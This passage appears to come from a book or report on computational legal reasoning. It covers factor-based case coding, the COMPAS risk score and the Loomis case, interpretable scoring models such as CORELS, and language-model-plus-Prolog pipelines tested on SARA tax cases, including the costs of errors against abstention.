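Of the 30 new cases, the program got only *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* wrong, because the researchers had assigned it a factor that did not apply. Without that factor, the program would have reached the right result. The researchers could find their mistake because the explanation listed every factor.

Coding a case is hard because a factor is already a legal conclusion. Applying the factor "the information could be reverse-engineered" requires a judgment about effort, even though it sounds like a fact, because nearly any product's secrets can be uncovered eventually. In *Technicon Data Systems v. Curtis 1000* (1984), an American court held that a secret was not readily ascertainable where an attempt to reverse-engineer it had taken over two thousand hours and still not produced a fully working product. The list of factors doesn't specify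 whether a secret that takes 500 hours to uncover is readily ascertainable, so whoever codes a new case has to decide.

Even the wording of a question can cause errors. According to Collenette and colleagues' article, answering yes to "Was the defendant prevented from accessing a lawyer?" adds factor f40 to the case, but in the printed code f40 means that the defendant was not prevented. The code also reports that the defendant was prevented whenever f40 is missing, so a skipped question would count as a breach.

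Language models could do much of this reading, and the results on short texts are encouraging. Zhang and Ashley had models write and label passages of two to four sentences about the 26 CATO factors. In a blind check of 220 passages, human judgement matched the models' labels in 217, or 98.6 percent. But these passages were easy to label, since most contained a single factor and the researchers had already discarded any in which the labelling did not confirm the intended factor. Real judgments are long and mix several factors with disputed facts. Zhang and Ashley propose testing full judicial opinions and case files next.

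Their main experiment examined the internal activity of three small language models. A simple classifier using only this activity could tell almost perfectly whether a passage contained a given factor. A classifier using only words and word pairs could do the same, so the result does not show that the models represented the legal idea behind the wording. In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best single signal for two different factors: that others could reverse-engineer the information, and that the defendant had done so. A model that confuses the two when coding a case may record that the defendant reverse-engineered the information when it was only possible to do so.

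Some recent systems use the word "factor" more loosely. *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction (2026)* uses statistics to pick candidate keywords from a case, then a language model to separate the important ones from noise such as names of people and places. A keyword can help predict a judgment without being a reason for either side. Horty's tests depend on which side each factor favours, so they cannot be applied to keywords alone.

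Once the factors are known, a language model might also compare the cases. Zhang, Gray and colleagues tested this on 253 invented pairs of trade secret cases for each task. Every case had four factors. The models received the factors and CATO's hierarchy in structured form, so they did not have to extract anything. A solver supplied the correct answers.

| Task | Accuracy of five reasoning models |
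|---|---|
| List all distinctions between two cases | 100% |
| Decide whether a given distinction can be emphasised or downplayed | 65–92% |
| List all significant distinctions | 11–34% |

The scoring counted a list with even one mistake as wrong. In one example, a model missed a single link in the hierarchy and called a distinction significant when the other side could have downplayed it. Longer reasoning did not mean a better answer. On the second task, GPT-5 wrote about 45 percent more when it was wrong than when it was right.

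All the models date from 2025, and current ones may do far better. But the solver applies the same rules without error and at almost no cost, so an agency gains little by using a language model for this step, even a newer one. Language models are more useful for extracting the factors, because no solver can do that and a person can check each factor against the passage it came from.

### A case that turns on something new

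A list of factors includes only those its writers thought of. Suppose Carla's flat is warm and dry with a sound stair, but a delivery company has opened a drone depot on the roof and nobody can sleep in the flat. She answers no to every question in the tree, so the result is that her flat is fit. An official who visited would quickly notice the problem, and a language model given her letter of complaint might also identify it.

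*Karanović* gives the objection some support. The court's database classifies it as contributing significantly to the development of case law, and Collenette and colleagues think this made its factors harder to assign. One case is weak evidence, but such a program could easily score 97 percent on a mixed sample and do much worse on the cases that change the law.

The theory accommodates new factors more easily than the software does. In both of Horty's models, a court may depart from a precedent when the new case has an opposing factor that the earlier one lacked, even if nobody had listed that factor before. If a tribunal rules that constant noise makes Carla's flat unfit, a programmer can add a noise factor to the tree and record the ruling beside it. Each node depends only on the nodes directly below it, so the rules on heating and stairs stay the same. Changing how a trained neural network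 treats noise may require collecting new examples and retraining it, and a single ruling provides only one example.

The program can't detect that something is missing. The simplest safeguard is to ask at the end if anything else affects whether a person could live in the home. If the applicant answers yes, the system abstains and an official reads the file. Many people will answer yes, some for irrelevant reasons, so the agency would save less time than it hoped.

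Adding a factor also affects the old precedents. Suppose the agency adds "the city has lent the applicant heaters" to its list after Ben's case. Nobody recorded loans of heaters when Ana's tribunal sat, so the program will treat her case as one without them. The agency could avoid following her precedent whenever an applicant has borrowed heaters, even if Ana had borrowed them too. Before the new factor goes into use, somebody has to reread the earlier judgments and mark the factor in each as "present", "absent" or "not known".

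## Simple scoring models in place of opaque risk scores

An explicit risk score traces back to data about other people rather than to a clause in a statute, because no statute determines whether someone released from prison will commit another crime. The law can define what counts as reoffending, forbid the use of a trait such as religion, and limit what a judge may do with a prediction, but it does not supply the score's weights. Nobody can check the prediction when it is made. It takes years to find out whether it was right, and this is impossible if a judge keeps the person in prison because of the score.

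### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS is a commercial tool that many American courts and prison services use to estimate the risk of reoffending. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes its input as 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The output is a score from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as high risk. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) shows that the documentation presents the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of two ages and three subscales, but gives every weight only as the letter "w". COMPAS may therefore be a readable model that its owner keeps secret, much like the Dutch SyRI system.

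Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge named them among his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

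In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge a COMPAS calculation he was not allowed to see. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to the report, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests. Checking them would reveal a wrong input but not an unreasonable weight. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that being a man raised his score, while the State believed the software only compared men with other men. The court upheld the sentence without settling the disagreement, because it thought either use made the scores more accurate.

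The court did limit what judges may do with a score. They may consider it when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, set the terms of probation, or assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, it may not be the deciding factor on safe supervision, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. These limits are hard to apply, since a judge who rules out supervision in the community has usually chosen prison. Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

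- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
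- The developer intended it for decisions by the prison service, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads the warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not how to check whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

### How a computer finds a short rule list

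Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that learns a complete prediction model short enough to print in a court report. From court records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a model equivalent to this one:

```
1. Man aged 18 to 20:                      predict reoffending
2. Otherwise, aged 21 to 23
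   with 2 or 3 prior offences:             predict reoffending
3. Otherwise, more than 3 prior offences:  predict reoffending
4. Everyone else:                          predict no reoffending
```

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is a small penalty that the user sets, and the final "everyone else" line does not count as a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1 percent of the cases.

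There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS discards most of them in bulk. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 34 percent of cases wrong, for a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. The program then tries a pair of rules as the start of a list and finds that these two alone get 36 percent of all cases wrong, for a total of 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38. Adding more rules can't undo these mistakes, because each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits, so the program can drop every list that begins with this pair. Once it has checked or dropped every possible list, it has proved that no better one exists. The proof covers only the training records and the conditions the program could choose from, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will be accurate for next year's defendants.

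This list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will reoffend and that a 19-year-old woman with the same record will not. That is objectionable, and anyone who reads the list can see it. Loomis had to argue about whether COMPAS used sex in this way at all. If he had been scored with this list, he could have started with whether the law allows it.

### A point score worked by hand

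Point scores are much older. According to *FasterRisk* (2022), early work by Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate their chances on parole. Experts often choose the points themselves, or analysts fit a statistical model and round its weights, which can make the resulting probabilities inaccurate. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, instead search directly for the best whole numbers, for example between −5 and 5. Their method minimises

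average loss + C × number of items used

The loss measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit what happened, and C sets how much an additional item must improve the fit to be included. The search can take impractically long in the worst case, but on many real datasets it finishes within minutes.

Consider an invented score with three items. Everyone starts at −1.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
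| Under 25 | +1 |
| 40 or older | −1 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | +2 |

A total of s points corresponds to a risk of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

| Total | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

Dan is 23 and has six earlier arrests on file. His total is −1 + 1 + 2 = 2, which means a risk of 88.1 percent. If he does reoffend, this prediction adds a loss of −ln 0.881 ≈ 0.13. If he doesn't, it adds −ln 0.119 ≈ 2.13, so the method penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

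Now suppose that two of the six arrests belong to another man with the same name. Dan then has four arrests, his score drops by two points, and his predicted risk falls to 50 percent. He can work this out on paper and show a judge exactly how much the error matters. He can also see that the score is crude. Even with the corrected record, his predicted risk will drop from 50 to 26.9 percent on his 25th birthday, and a person with four arrests gets the same score as a person of the same age with none. The table also gives no guidance on what a judge should do at 73 percent. Someone has to choose the cut-off for detention, and that choice depends on how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime.

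### The comparisons with COMPAS

Most of the early comparisons used the Broward County records, which the news organisation ProPublica collected. The version in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* covers 7,214 people, a little under half of whom reoffended within two years. A model that predicted no reoffending for everyone would therefore be right slightly more than half the time.

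On records held back from training, rule lists from CORELS were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a simple formula with two inputs performed nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice also did as well as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with human participants, who were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS and 68 percent for a standard statistical model. Algorithms predicted better than people under other conditions.

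These results count against COMPAS, but they don't show that simple models match the best opaque ones, because COMPAS dates from the 1990s and was not built with modern machine learning. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a harder test, using data from Broward County and Kentucky. Opaque models were not significantly better than readable ones on any of its 12 tasks, which were to predict six kinds of crime over six months and over two years. Models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other, which supports Wisconsin's warning about a national sample.

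Cynthia Rudin, who argues for using readable models instead of explaining opaque ones, co-wrote both the CORELS and Kentucky studies. Tests by other teams are therefore especially important.

### A newer test in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to inform parole and other decisions. An outside audit in 2024 recommended replacing it with CatBoost, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compares CatBoost with a whole-number point score, using data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019.

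They first had to establish who had reoffended, and for this the law did have a rule. A return to prison does not count if the sentence is for a crime committed before the first term. The team wrote the legal definition as a program and corrected the program until its answers fully matched those of justice department specialists. They then trained both models on people released before 2019 and tested them on the 1,881 people released that year, 29 percent of whom reoffended within five years.

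| | Point score | CatBoost | RisCanvi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 43.0% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Reoffenders missed | 17.0% | 12.1% | 84.3% |

RisCanvi has the highest accuracy only because it rarely predicts reoffending. A program that never predicted it would have been 71 percent accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. The point score and CatBoost score almost the same on that measure. CatBoost was about two percentage points ahead on the training data, but most of that lead disappeared on new people. RisCanvi is itself a weighted sum, so a simple form alone does not make a model good.

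Of the two new models, CatBoost missed fewer reoffenders, while the point score wrongly flagged fewer people and spread those false alarms more evenly across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The point score could draw on 43 items and give as many as 100 points for one, so it was not necessarily short. The search that produced it stopped after four hours without proof that it had found the best score. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison on general tabular data, similarly reports that the method for finding sparser decision trees needs up to a hundred times more computing time. An agency needs that extra time only when it trains the model, not for each defendant.

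### Why many models do equally well

Suppose 100 people have identical files, and 60 of them reoffend. Any model that uses only these files must give all 100 the same prediction, so it will be wrong about at least 40. A larger neural network cannot do better, because the files don't contain whatever separates the 60 from the 40. When data has a lot of this unpredictable variation, which statisticians call noise, very different models come close to the same maximum accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

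*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why some of these models are likely to be simple. With noisy data, a complicated model partly learns chance patterns in the training records and does worse on new cases, so analysts move to simpler kinds of model. Simple models can also imitate complicated ones fairly closely. If a complicated model is good and all models sufficiently close to it are good too, one of them is probably simpler. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under stated assumptions. An agency cannot easily tell in advance whether its data meet those assumptions, but it can train both kinds of model and compare them.

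A simple scoring model must still be able to represent how risk varies. Rudin points out that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Age brackets like those in Dan's score can represent this pattern, but a single weight per year of age cannot.

The argument fails when there is little noise and the rule behind the answers is complicated, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges. In tax law, for example, identical files get identical answers, but those answers depend on hundreds of conditions, and a short table of points that was right for most taxpayers would be unlawful for the rest. Free text is another example. A careful reader can usually tell whether a probation report describes a relapse into drug use, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate language and vision. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports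 that some partly readable neural networks for images matched ordinary ones, but no defendant could work through one on paper.

Having many good models to choose from also creates a problem for anyone who chooses a readable one. Singh and Castillo collected 78 point scores with nearly equal accuracy on the training data. All 78 made the same prediction for almost 70 percent of the people in the test. For the others, more than 500 people, the prediction depended on which score the prison service happened to pick. A prisoner in this group could fairly ask why he should stay in prison because of one score when an equally good one would favour his release.

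Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 scores assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the single point score in the table, this rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0 to 27.8 percent but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0 to 31.1 percent. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the data do not show which policy is better, and a legislature or a court would have to decide.

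### Biased records

A readable score can still be unjust. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents collect more arrests for the same behaviour, and the item "five or more earlier arrests" then raises their risk scores. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's 2016 report that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

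Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They also argue that ProPublica was wrong to assume that the score changes evenly with age, although the COMPAS documentation states that it does. Their partial reconstruction suggests that it does not, and that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race once age and criminal history are accounted for. Like ProPublica, they lack the formula, so they cannot confirm this. If the formula were public, nobody would need to reconstruct it, and people could debate whether it is fair.

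But the age example also shows that a score can burden one group more heavily without containing any suspicious item, so reading the items is not enough to detect bias. The outcome the model predicts may also be biased. If the training data count an arrest as reoffending, over-policed people will appear to reoffend more, and a model that reproduces this will look accurate. Wang and colleagues count only new charges that lead to a conviction, and Singh and Castillo count only returns to prison to serve a sentence. These definitions exclude arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, but they don't account for crimes elsewhere that the police never looked for. Wang and colleagues add that judges without a score also rely on criminal records. That is a fair objection to abolishing scores, but it doesn't make the records less biased.

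### Gaming a published score

Defendants who know how a score assigns points may try to change their answers, but a score based on age and past arrests is hard to game because they cannot change either. COMPAS is easier to game, even though its scoring is secret, because it asks defendants about their friends' drug use and how hard it is to find a well-paid job, and most of them can guess which answers look better.

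RisCanvi uses 23 items that are supposed to change, including level of education, so a prisoner who studies to lower his score is doing what the prison wants. Singh and Castillo restricted their point scores so that progress on such an item can never raise the estimated risk. Progress may still fail to lower the score if an updated version drops the item. It may also lower the score without making the prisoner less likely to reoffend, because an item can predict reoffending without causing it. If many prisoners enrolled in a course only for the points, enrolment would become a poorer predictor, and the prison service would have to retrain the score.

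Secrecy is easier to defend in the selection of tax returns for inspection, where the people being scored choose most of what they report.

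## Using language models to turn case facts into logic

A risk score needs only a few tidy entries, such as an age and a number of arrests, but most case files consist largely of prose. Before a solver can apply section 3 of the rent statute to Ana, someone has to turn the inspector's report into a fact that the rule base recognises. A language model can do this in a pipeline with four steps:

1. The language model reads the case description and writes the facts in the vocabulary of the rule base.
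2. A program combines these facts with the rule base and a query, such as how much tax someone owes.
3. The solver runs the query.
4. The system returns the result with its trace, or abstains and passes the case to a person.

The solver treats the model's facts as true, so a misread date can do as much damage as a wrong rule.

### One tax case from text to result

*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) works through the case of a widow called Alice from SARA, a collection of test cases on US tax law. The version below rewords the case slightly and gives its main facts in SARA's notation.

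Alice and Bob married on 3 February 1998. Their son Charlie was born on 1 April 1999. Bob died on 1 January 2017. In 2019 Charlie lives in the main home that Alice keeps up. Her gross income that year is $236,422, and she takes the standard deduction. How much tax does she owe for 2019?

Facts
  marriage_(m).   agent_(m, alice).   agent_(m, bob).
                  start_(m, "1998-02-03").
  son_(s).        agent_(s, charlie). patient_(s, alice).
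                  patient_(s, bob).   start_(s, "1999-04-01").
  death_(d).      agent_(d, bob).     start_(d, "2017-01-01").
  residence_(r).  agent_(r, alice).   agent_(r, charlie).
                  patient_(r, house). start_(r, "2019-01-01").
  income_(i).     agent_(i, alice).   amount_(i, 236422).
                  start_(i, "2019-12-31").

Query
  tax(alice, 2019, Amount).

Result
  Amount = 62000
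```

Each event has a label, such as "m" for the marriage, and other facts link people, dates and amounts to that label. The standard deduction needs no fact because the rules apply it by default.

To find the tax, the solver first needs Alice's status. Section 2 counts a taxpayer as a surviving spouse if the husband or wife died in either of the two years before the tax year and the taxpayer keeps a home for a dependent child. Bob died in 2017, so Alice qualifies for 2019. She gets the rates for married couples and a deduction of $24,000, which leaves a taxable income of $212,422. In her bracket the tax is $35,928.50 plus 36 percent of everything above $140,000:

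35,928.50 + 0.36 × (212,422 − 140,000) = 62,000.42

If Bob had died one day earlier, Alice would not have qualified. So if a model recorded the year of his death as 2016, the solver would compute the wrong tax even though its rules were correct.

Sadowski and Chudziak's own system uses broader facts, inferring that Alice is a surviving spouse from "Alice has a deceased spouse" and "Alice maintains a household for a dependent". Neither fact says when her spouse died, so the inference as printed would also give the favourable rates to someone widowed ten years earlier. Such broad facts let the language model decide part of the legal question while it appears only to be translating. Designers can limit this by keeping the facts close to the wording of the case description. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tell the model not to state that a section applies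 unless the case description says so.

### The SARA test cases

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduces SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment. The team edited nine sections of the US tax code, on subjects such as tax rates, marriage and dependants, and wrote 376 short cases about them. In 276 cases, the question is yes-or-no, usually whether a subsection applies. The team wrote these in pairs, with one case where the subsection applies and one where it does not. In the other 100, which the team made by combining pairs of the earlier cases, the question is how much tax someone owes. The team also translated every section and case into Prolog by hand, and a Prolog solver then gave the expected answer to all 376.

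The language models of 2020 did little better than guessing. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) left the 100 tax cases out of their test because GPT-3 still reasoned badly with large numbers.

SARA is much easier to read than a real case file. The average case has 46 words, and the editing removed ambiguities and references to other parts of the tax code. No term in SARA is as vague as "unfit to live in". A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would extract facts from a long inspection report whose author contradicts the tenant.

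The solver's perfect score also included a wrong answer. *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) identifies a case in which Bob met the conditions to be Alice's dependant, but the expected answer said he did not. The solver gave the same wrong answer because the closed-world assumption had triggered an exception.

The same paper tested how well older, smaller language models could extract the facts for the hand-written rules. With the best model, the system gave the right answer in 89 percent of yes-or-no cases and 60 percent of tax cases, allowing some error in the amounts. These scores are less impressive given that a program that extracted no facts scored 71 and 25 percent. The solver answers "no" when it cannot prove anything, which is often correct in yes-or-no cases. The models left facts out more often than they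 made them up, and a single omission could spoil a tax calculation. For example, missing the amount of an income was practically as harmful as missing the income altogether.

### What errors and refusals cost

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compares ways of solving the 100 tax cases, counting an answer as right only if it is correct to the nearest dollar. In the direct method, a language model reads the statute and the case and gives the tax. In a second method, the model writes a Prolog program containing the facts and the necessary rules, and the system abstains if the program fails or takes more than ten seconds. In a third, the model writes only the facts, and the solver applies SARA's hand-written rules.

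To compare errors with refusals, Jurayj and colleagues imagine a firm that files people's taxes and pays for its own mistakes. If y is the correct tax and ŷ the system's answer, a case costs the firm:

```
ŷ − y            if the system overstates the tax
0.2 × (y − ŷ)    if it understates the tax by more than
                 $5,000 and by more than 10% of y
$270             if it abstains
$0               otherwise
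```

The 20 percent is the US penalty for a substantial understatement of tax, and $270 is what the average American spends on filing a return. The average over all cases is the firm's break-even price, excluding the cost of running the model, which is under a dollar per question.

Suppose the system tells Alice that she owes $63,000. She overpays by $1,000, and the firm has to refund her. An answer of $50,000 costs the firm a penalty of $2,400. An answer of $56,000 costs the firm nothing, because it is less than 10 percent too low. The formula therefore assigns no cost to moderate understatements, even though Alice would still owe the missing $6,000 and perhaps interest.

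| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| o3, hand-written rules | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| GPT-5, hand-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-written rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |

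o3 did better with a solver in every respect except that it sometimes abstained. GPT-5 got 23 fewer cases right when it had to write the whole program, but its average cost fell by more than half. When it answered directly, it cost more than if it had refused every case. Its 24 wrong direct answers cost about $1,250 each, compared with about $240 each for the solver's 13 wrong answers. A few very large errors can dominate such averages, though, and the margin of error for GPT-5's direct cost is ±$288, so its saving is much less certain than o3's.

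With the hand-written rules, GPT-5 did best on cost, although GPT-4.1 got one more case right. GPT-4.1 cost almost 16 times as much because its eight errors averaged about $2,900, while GPT-5's nine averaged about $25. An agency that compared the two by accuracy alone would have picked the more expensive model.

In the tests with hand-written rules, the model also saw five similar cases with their correct translations. Two SARA tax cases can share material because the team built them by combining earlier ones, so an example may already have contained much of the translation the model needed. Such examples would help less with a taxpayer whose circumstances are unusual. Jurayj and colleagues also point out that these results required extra human work to translate the statutes and the examples first.

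### Memorised cases and altered ones

SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its cases and answers in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this with a multiple-choice quiz. The model sees four versions of a SARA case, which differ only in a few synonyms, and has to pick the original or answer "none of these". In a first round none of the four is the original, which shows which positions the model rarely picks. A second round puts the original in one of those positions. The measure of contamination is

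κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

where p is how often the model picks that position when it holds the original, and q how often it picks it otherwise. A model that goes from 10 to 91 percent scores 0.9.

The lowest estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 90.5 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for GPT-5.1 and 24.5 percent for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that some models have memorised the wording of the cases, but it doesn't prove that they have memorised the answers. A capable model might also identify the original because "equal to $0" sounds more natural than "equivalent to $0".

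Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore changed the test. They altered numbers in the cases by up to 30 percent, numbers in the rules, or both. They made the same changes in the text and in the Prolog code, then ran the code to get the new answers. The direct method received the altered statute as text, while the solver received it as hand-written rules with altered numbers. GPT-5's scores, in percent, were:

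| Task and method | Original | Cases altered | Rules altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions with arithmetic, direct | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Yes-or-no questions with arithmetic, Prolog | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Tax amounts, direct | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| Tax amounts, Prolog | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

The drop from 98 to 73 may not be entirely due to memory. False claims in the altered cases were only 1 to 5 percent above or below the correct amount, so a model had to calculate precisely to reject them. The tax amounts are a cleaner comparison because they involve no such claims. GPT-5 lost only six points on them, but GPT-5.1 fell from 82 to 66.

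Prolog also did not keep every model's scores stable. With both cases and rules altered, GPT-4.1 with Prolog fell from 94 to 84 percent on the yes-or-no questions with arithmetic, the same as its score without Prolog. On tax amounts, o4-mini fell from 85 to 70 percent with Prolog, but did even worse without it.

The direct method did better on questions that needed no arithmetic, such as whether someone is a dependant. GPT-5 got 90 percent of these right directly and 81 percent with Prolog, and rewording the cases hardly changed either score. Every other model tested also did better without Prolog. This is probably because these questions need only a short chain of reasoning, so the solver helps little, while translating the case into Prolog can lose facts.

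The solver's benefit also shrank as the models improved. On the original tax amounts, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 10 to 82 percent but GPT-5.1's only from 82 to 83. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones may gain even less from a solver on cases this short.

The plain version of Jurayj and colleagues' system, which used GPT-5 with hand-written rules, got 86 cases right and 9 wrong. Kordjamshidi and colleagues understate this result as 50 right and 2 wrong, using figures from a stricter variant that required two differently written programs to agree.

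### What the solver was given

The altered test favours the solver by design, because its correct answers come from running the solver's own hand-written rules on hand-written facts. If the language model extracts the right facts, the solver's answer must match the test's. A language model working directly has to find the rules in the text, apply them and do the arithmetic. If the hand-written rules misstate the statute, the test would even mark a model wrong for reading the statute correctly.

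The experiment shows that translating facts is a more stable task for most of these models than doing the whole calculation. An agency that already has a tested rule base and must update its amounts every year can therefore change the numbers in the code without worrying that the model will use last year's. An agency with no rule base would first have to pay for one or have a language model write it, and the altered test did not examine that second option.

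Part of the solver's advantage may also come from doing the arithmetic for the model. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) gave models no rule base, only the statute as a file, tools to search it, and the option of running calculations in Python. On a set of hard SARA tax cases, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30 to 60 percent. The weaker Qwen3.5-35B's score fell from 34 to 11 percent, so the tools helped only models that could use them well. A log of such a run can show which passages the model opened and what it calculated, but it contains no rule that a reviewer could compare with the statute before the next case.

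### The SOLAR system

Sadowski and Chudziak's system, SOLAR, also separates the rules from the facts, but language models write both. One model turns the statute into a vocabulary, a set of logical rules and a Python function that calculates the tax. The system tests these on sample cases and revises them until it solves every sample. For each new case, a model extracts the facts, a solver derives further facts such as "Alice is a surviving spouse", and the function calculates the tax.

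Models without special training in long reasoning averaged 18.8 percent when they answered directly and 76.4 percent with SOLAR. SOLAR's test counts an answer as right if it is within 10 percent of the correct one, so for Alice, anything from about $55,800 to $68,200 would pass. Jurayj and colleagues would mark almost all of those answers wrong, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

A simpler method produces much of the gain. When the same kind of model wrote a Python program for each case, without SOLAR's shared rules, the average was 58.3 percent. GPT-4.1 mini did almost as well this way as with SOLAR, while DeepSeek-V3 rose from 22.5 to 82.3 percent. The two reasoning models in the test did worse with SOLAR than without it. For example, o4-mini got 91.7 percent right when it answered directly and 87.5 percent with SOLAR.

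SOLAR's readable facts made its errors easy to diagnose. In one case, Alice had earned $33,408 and could claim four itemised deductions. The vocabulary had no term for an itemised deduction, so the model recorded her income and unmarried status but not the deductions, and the system overstated her tax. In other cases, the model recorded that a couple was married and filing jointly but omitted the separate fact linking the two spouses, which the function needed to add up their incomes. A developer can fix both faults once someone notices them, but the system did not flag either one.

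### When the system should refuse to answer

A pipeline that abstains only when its program crashes will miss most errors of this kind, because a program still runs when a date is wrong or the list of facts is empty. With hand-written rules, GPT-5 abstained in five of Jurayj and colleagues' cases and gave a wrong answer in nine. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness on harder problems, where models had to write both the rules and the facts. Models abstained more often when they used a solver than when they answered directly, but many of their programs still ran and gave wrong answers.

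A stricter system runs the model twice and abstains unless the results agree. With this check, GPT-4.1 using hand-written rules cut its wrong answers from 8 to 5 and its average cost from $248 to $40, though its abstentions rose from 5 to 14. For GPT-5, the same check raised the cost from $16 to $29 because it replaced cheap errors with abstentions at $270 each. When GPT-4.1's solver result had to match its direct answer, it made no errors, but it abstained on 53 of the 100 cases and cost $143.

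In general, abstaining pays when

chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of a referral

If an error costs $2,900 and a referral $270, the system should abstain whenever the chance of an error is above about 9 percent. If an error costs $25, less than the referral, it should never abstain. Estimating the chance of an error in an individual case is hard. Agreement between two runs is only a rough guide, because the model can misread the same sentence both times.

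Who pays for errors also affects where the threshold is set. Jurayj and colleagues' imaginary firm pays for its own, so it has a reason to decline doubtful cases. A benefits agency saves money when it wrongly denies Ana's claim and spends money when an official reviews her file. If it sets the threshold by its own budget, it will abstain too rarely, so the calculation should include what a wrongful denial costs Ana.

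Some checks can catch particular mistakes without estimating probabilities. Holzenberger and Van Durme link each event and person to the exact span of text in the case description, so a reviewer can quickly see whether the text supports a fact. This helps catch invented facts but not missing ones. When a fact is missing, the system can ask the user for it or give a conditional answer, as the British nationality program did.

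## Using language models to write the rules

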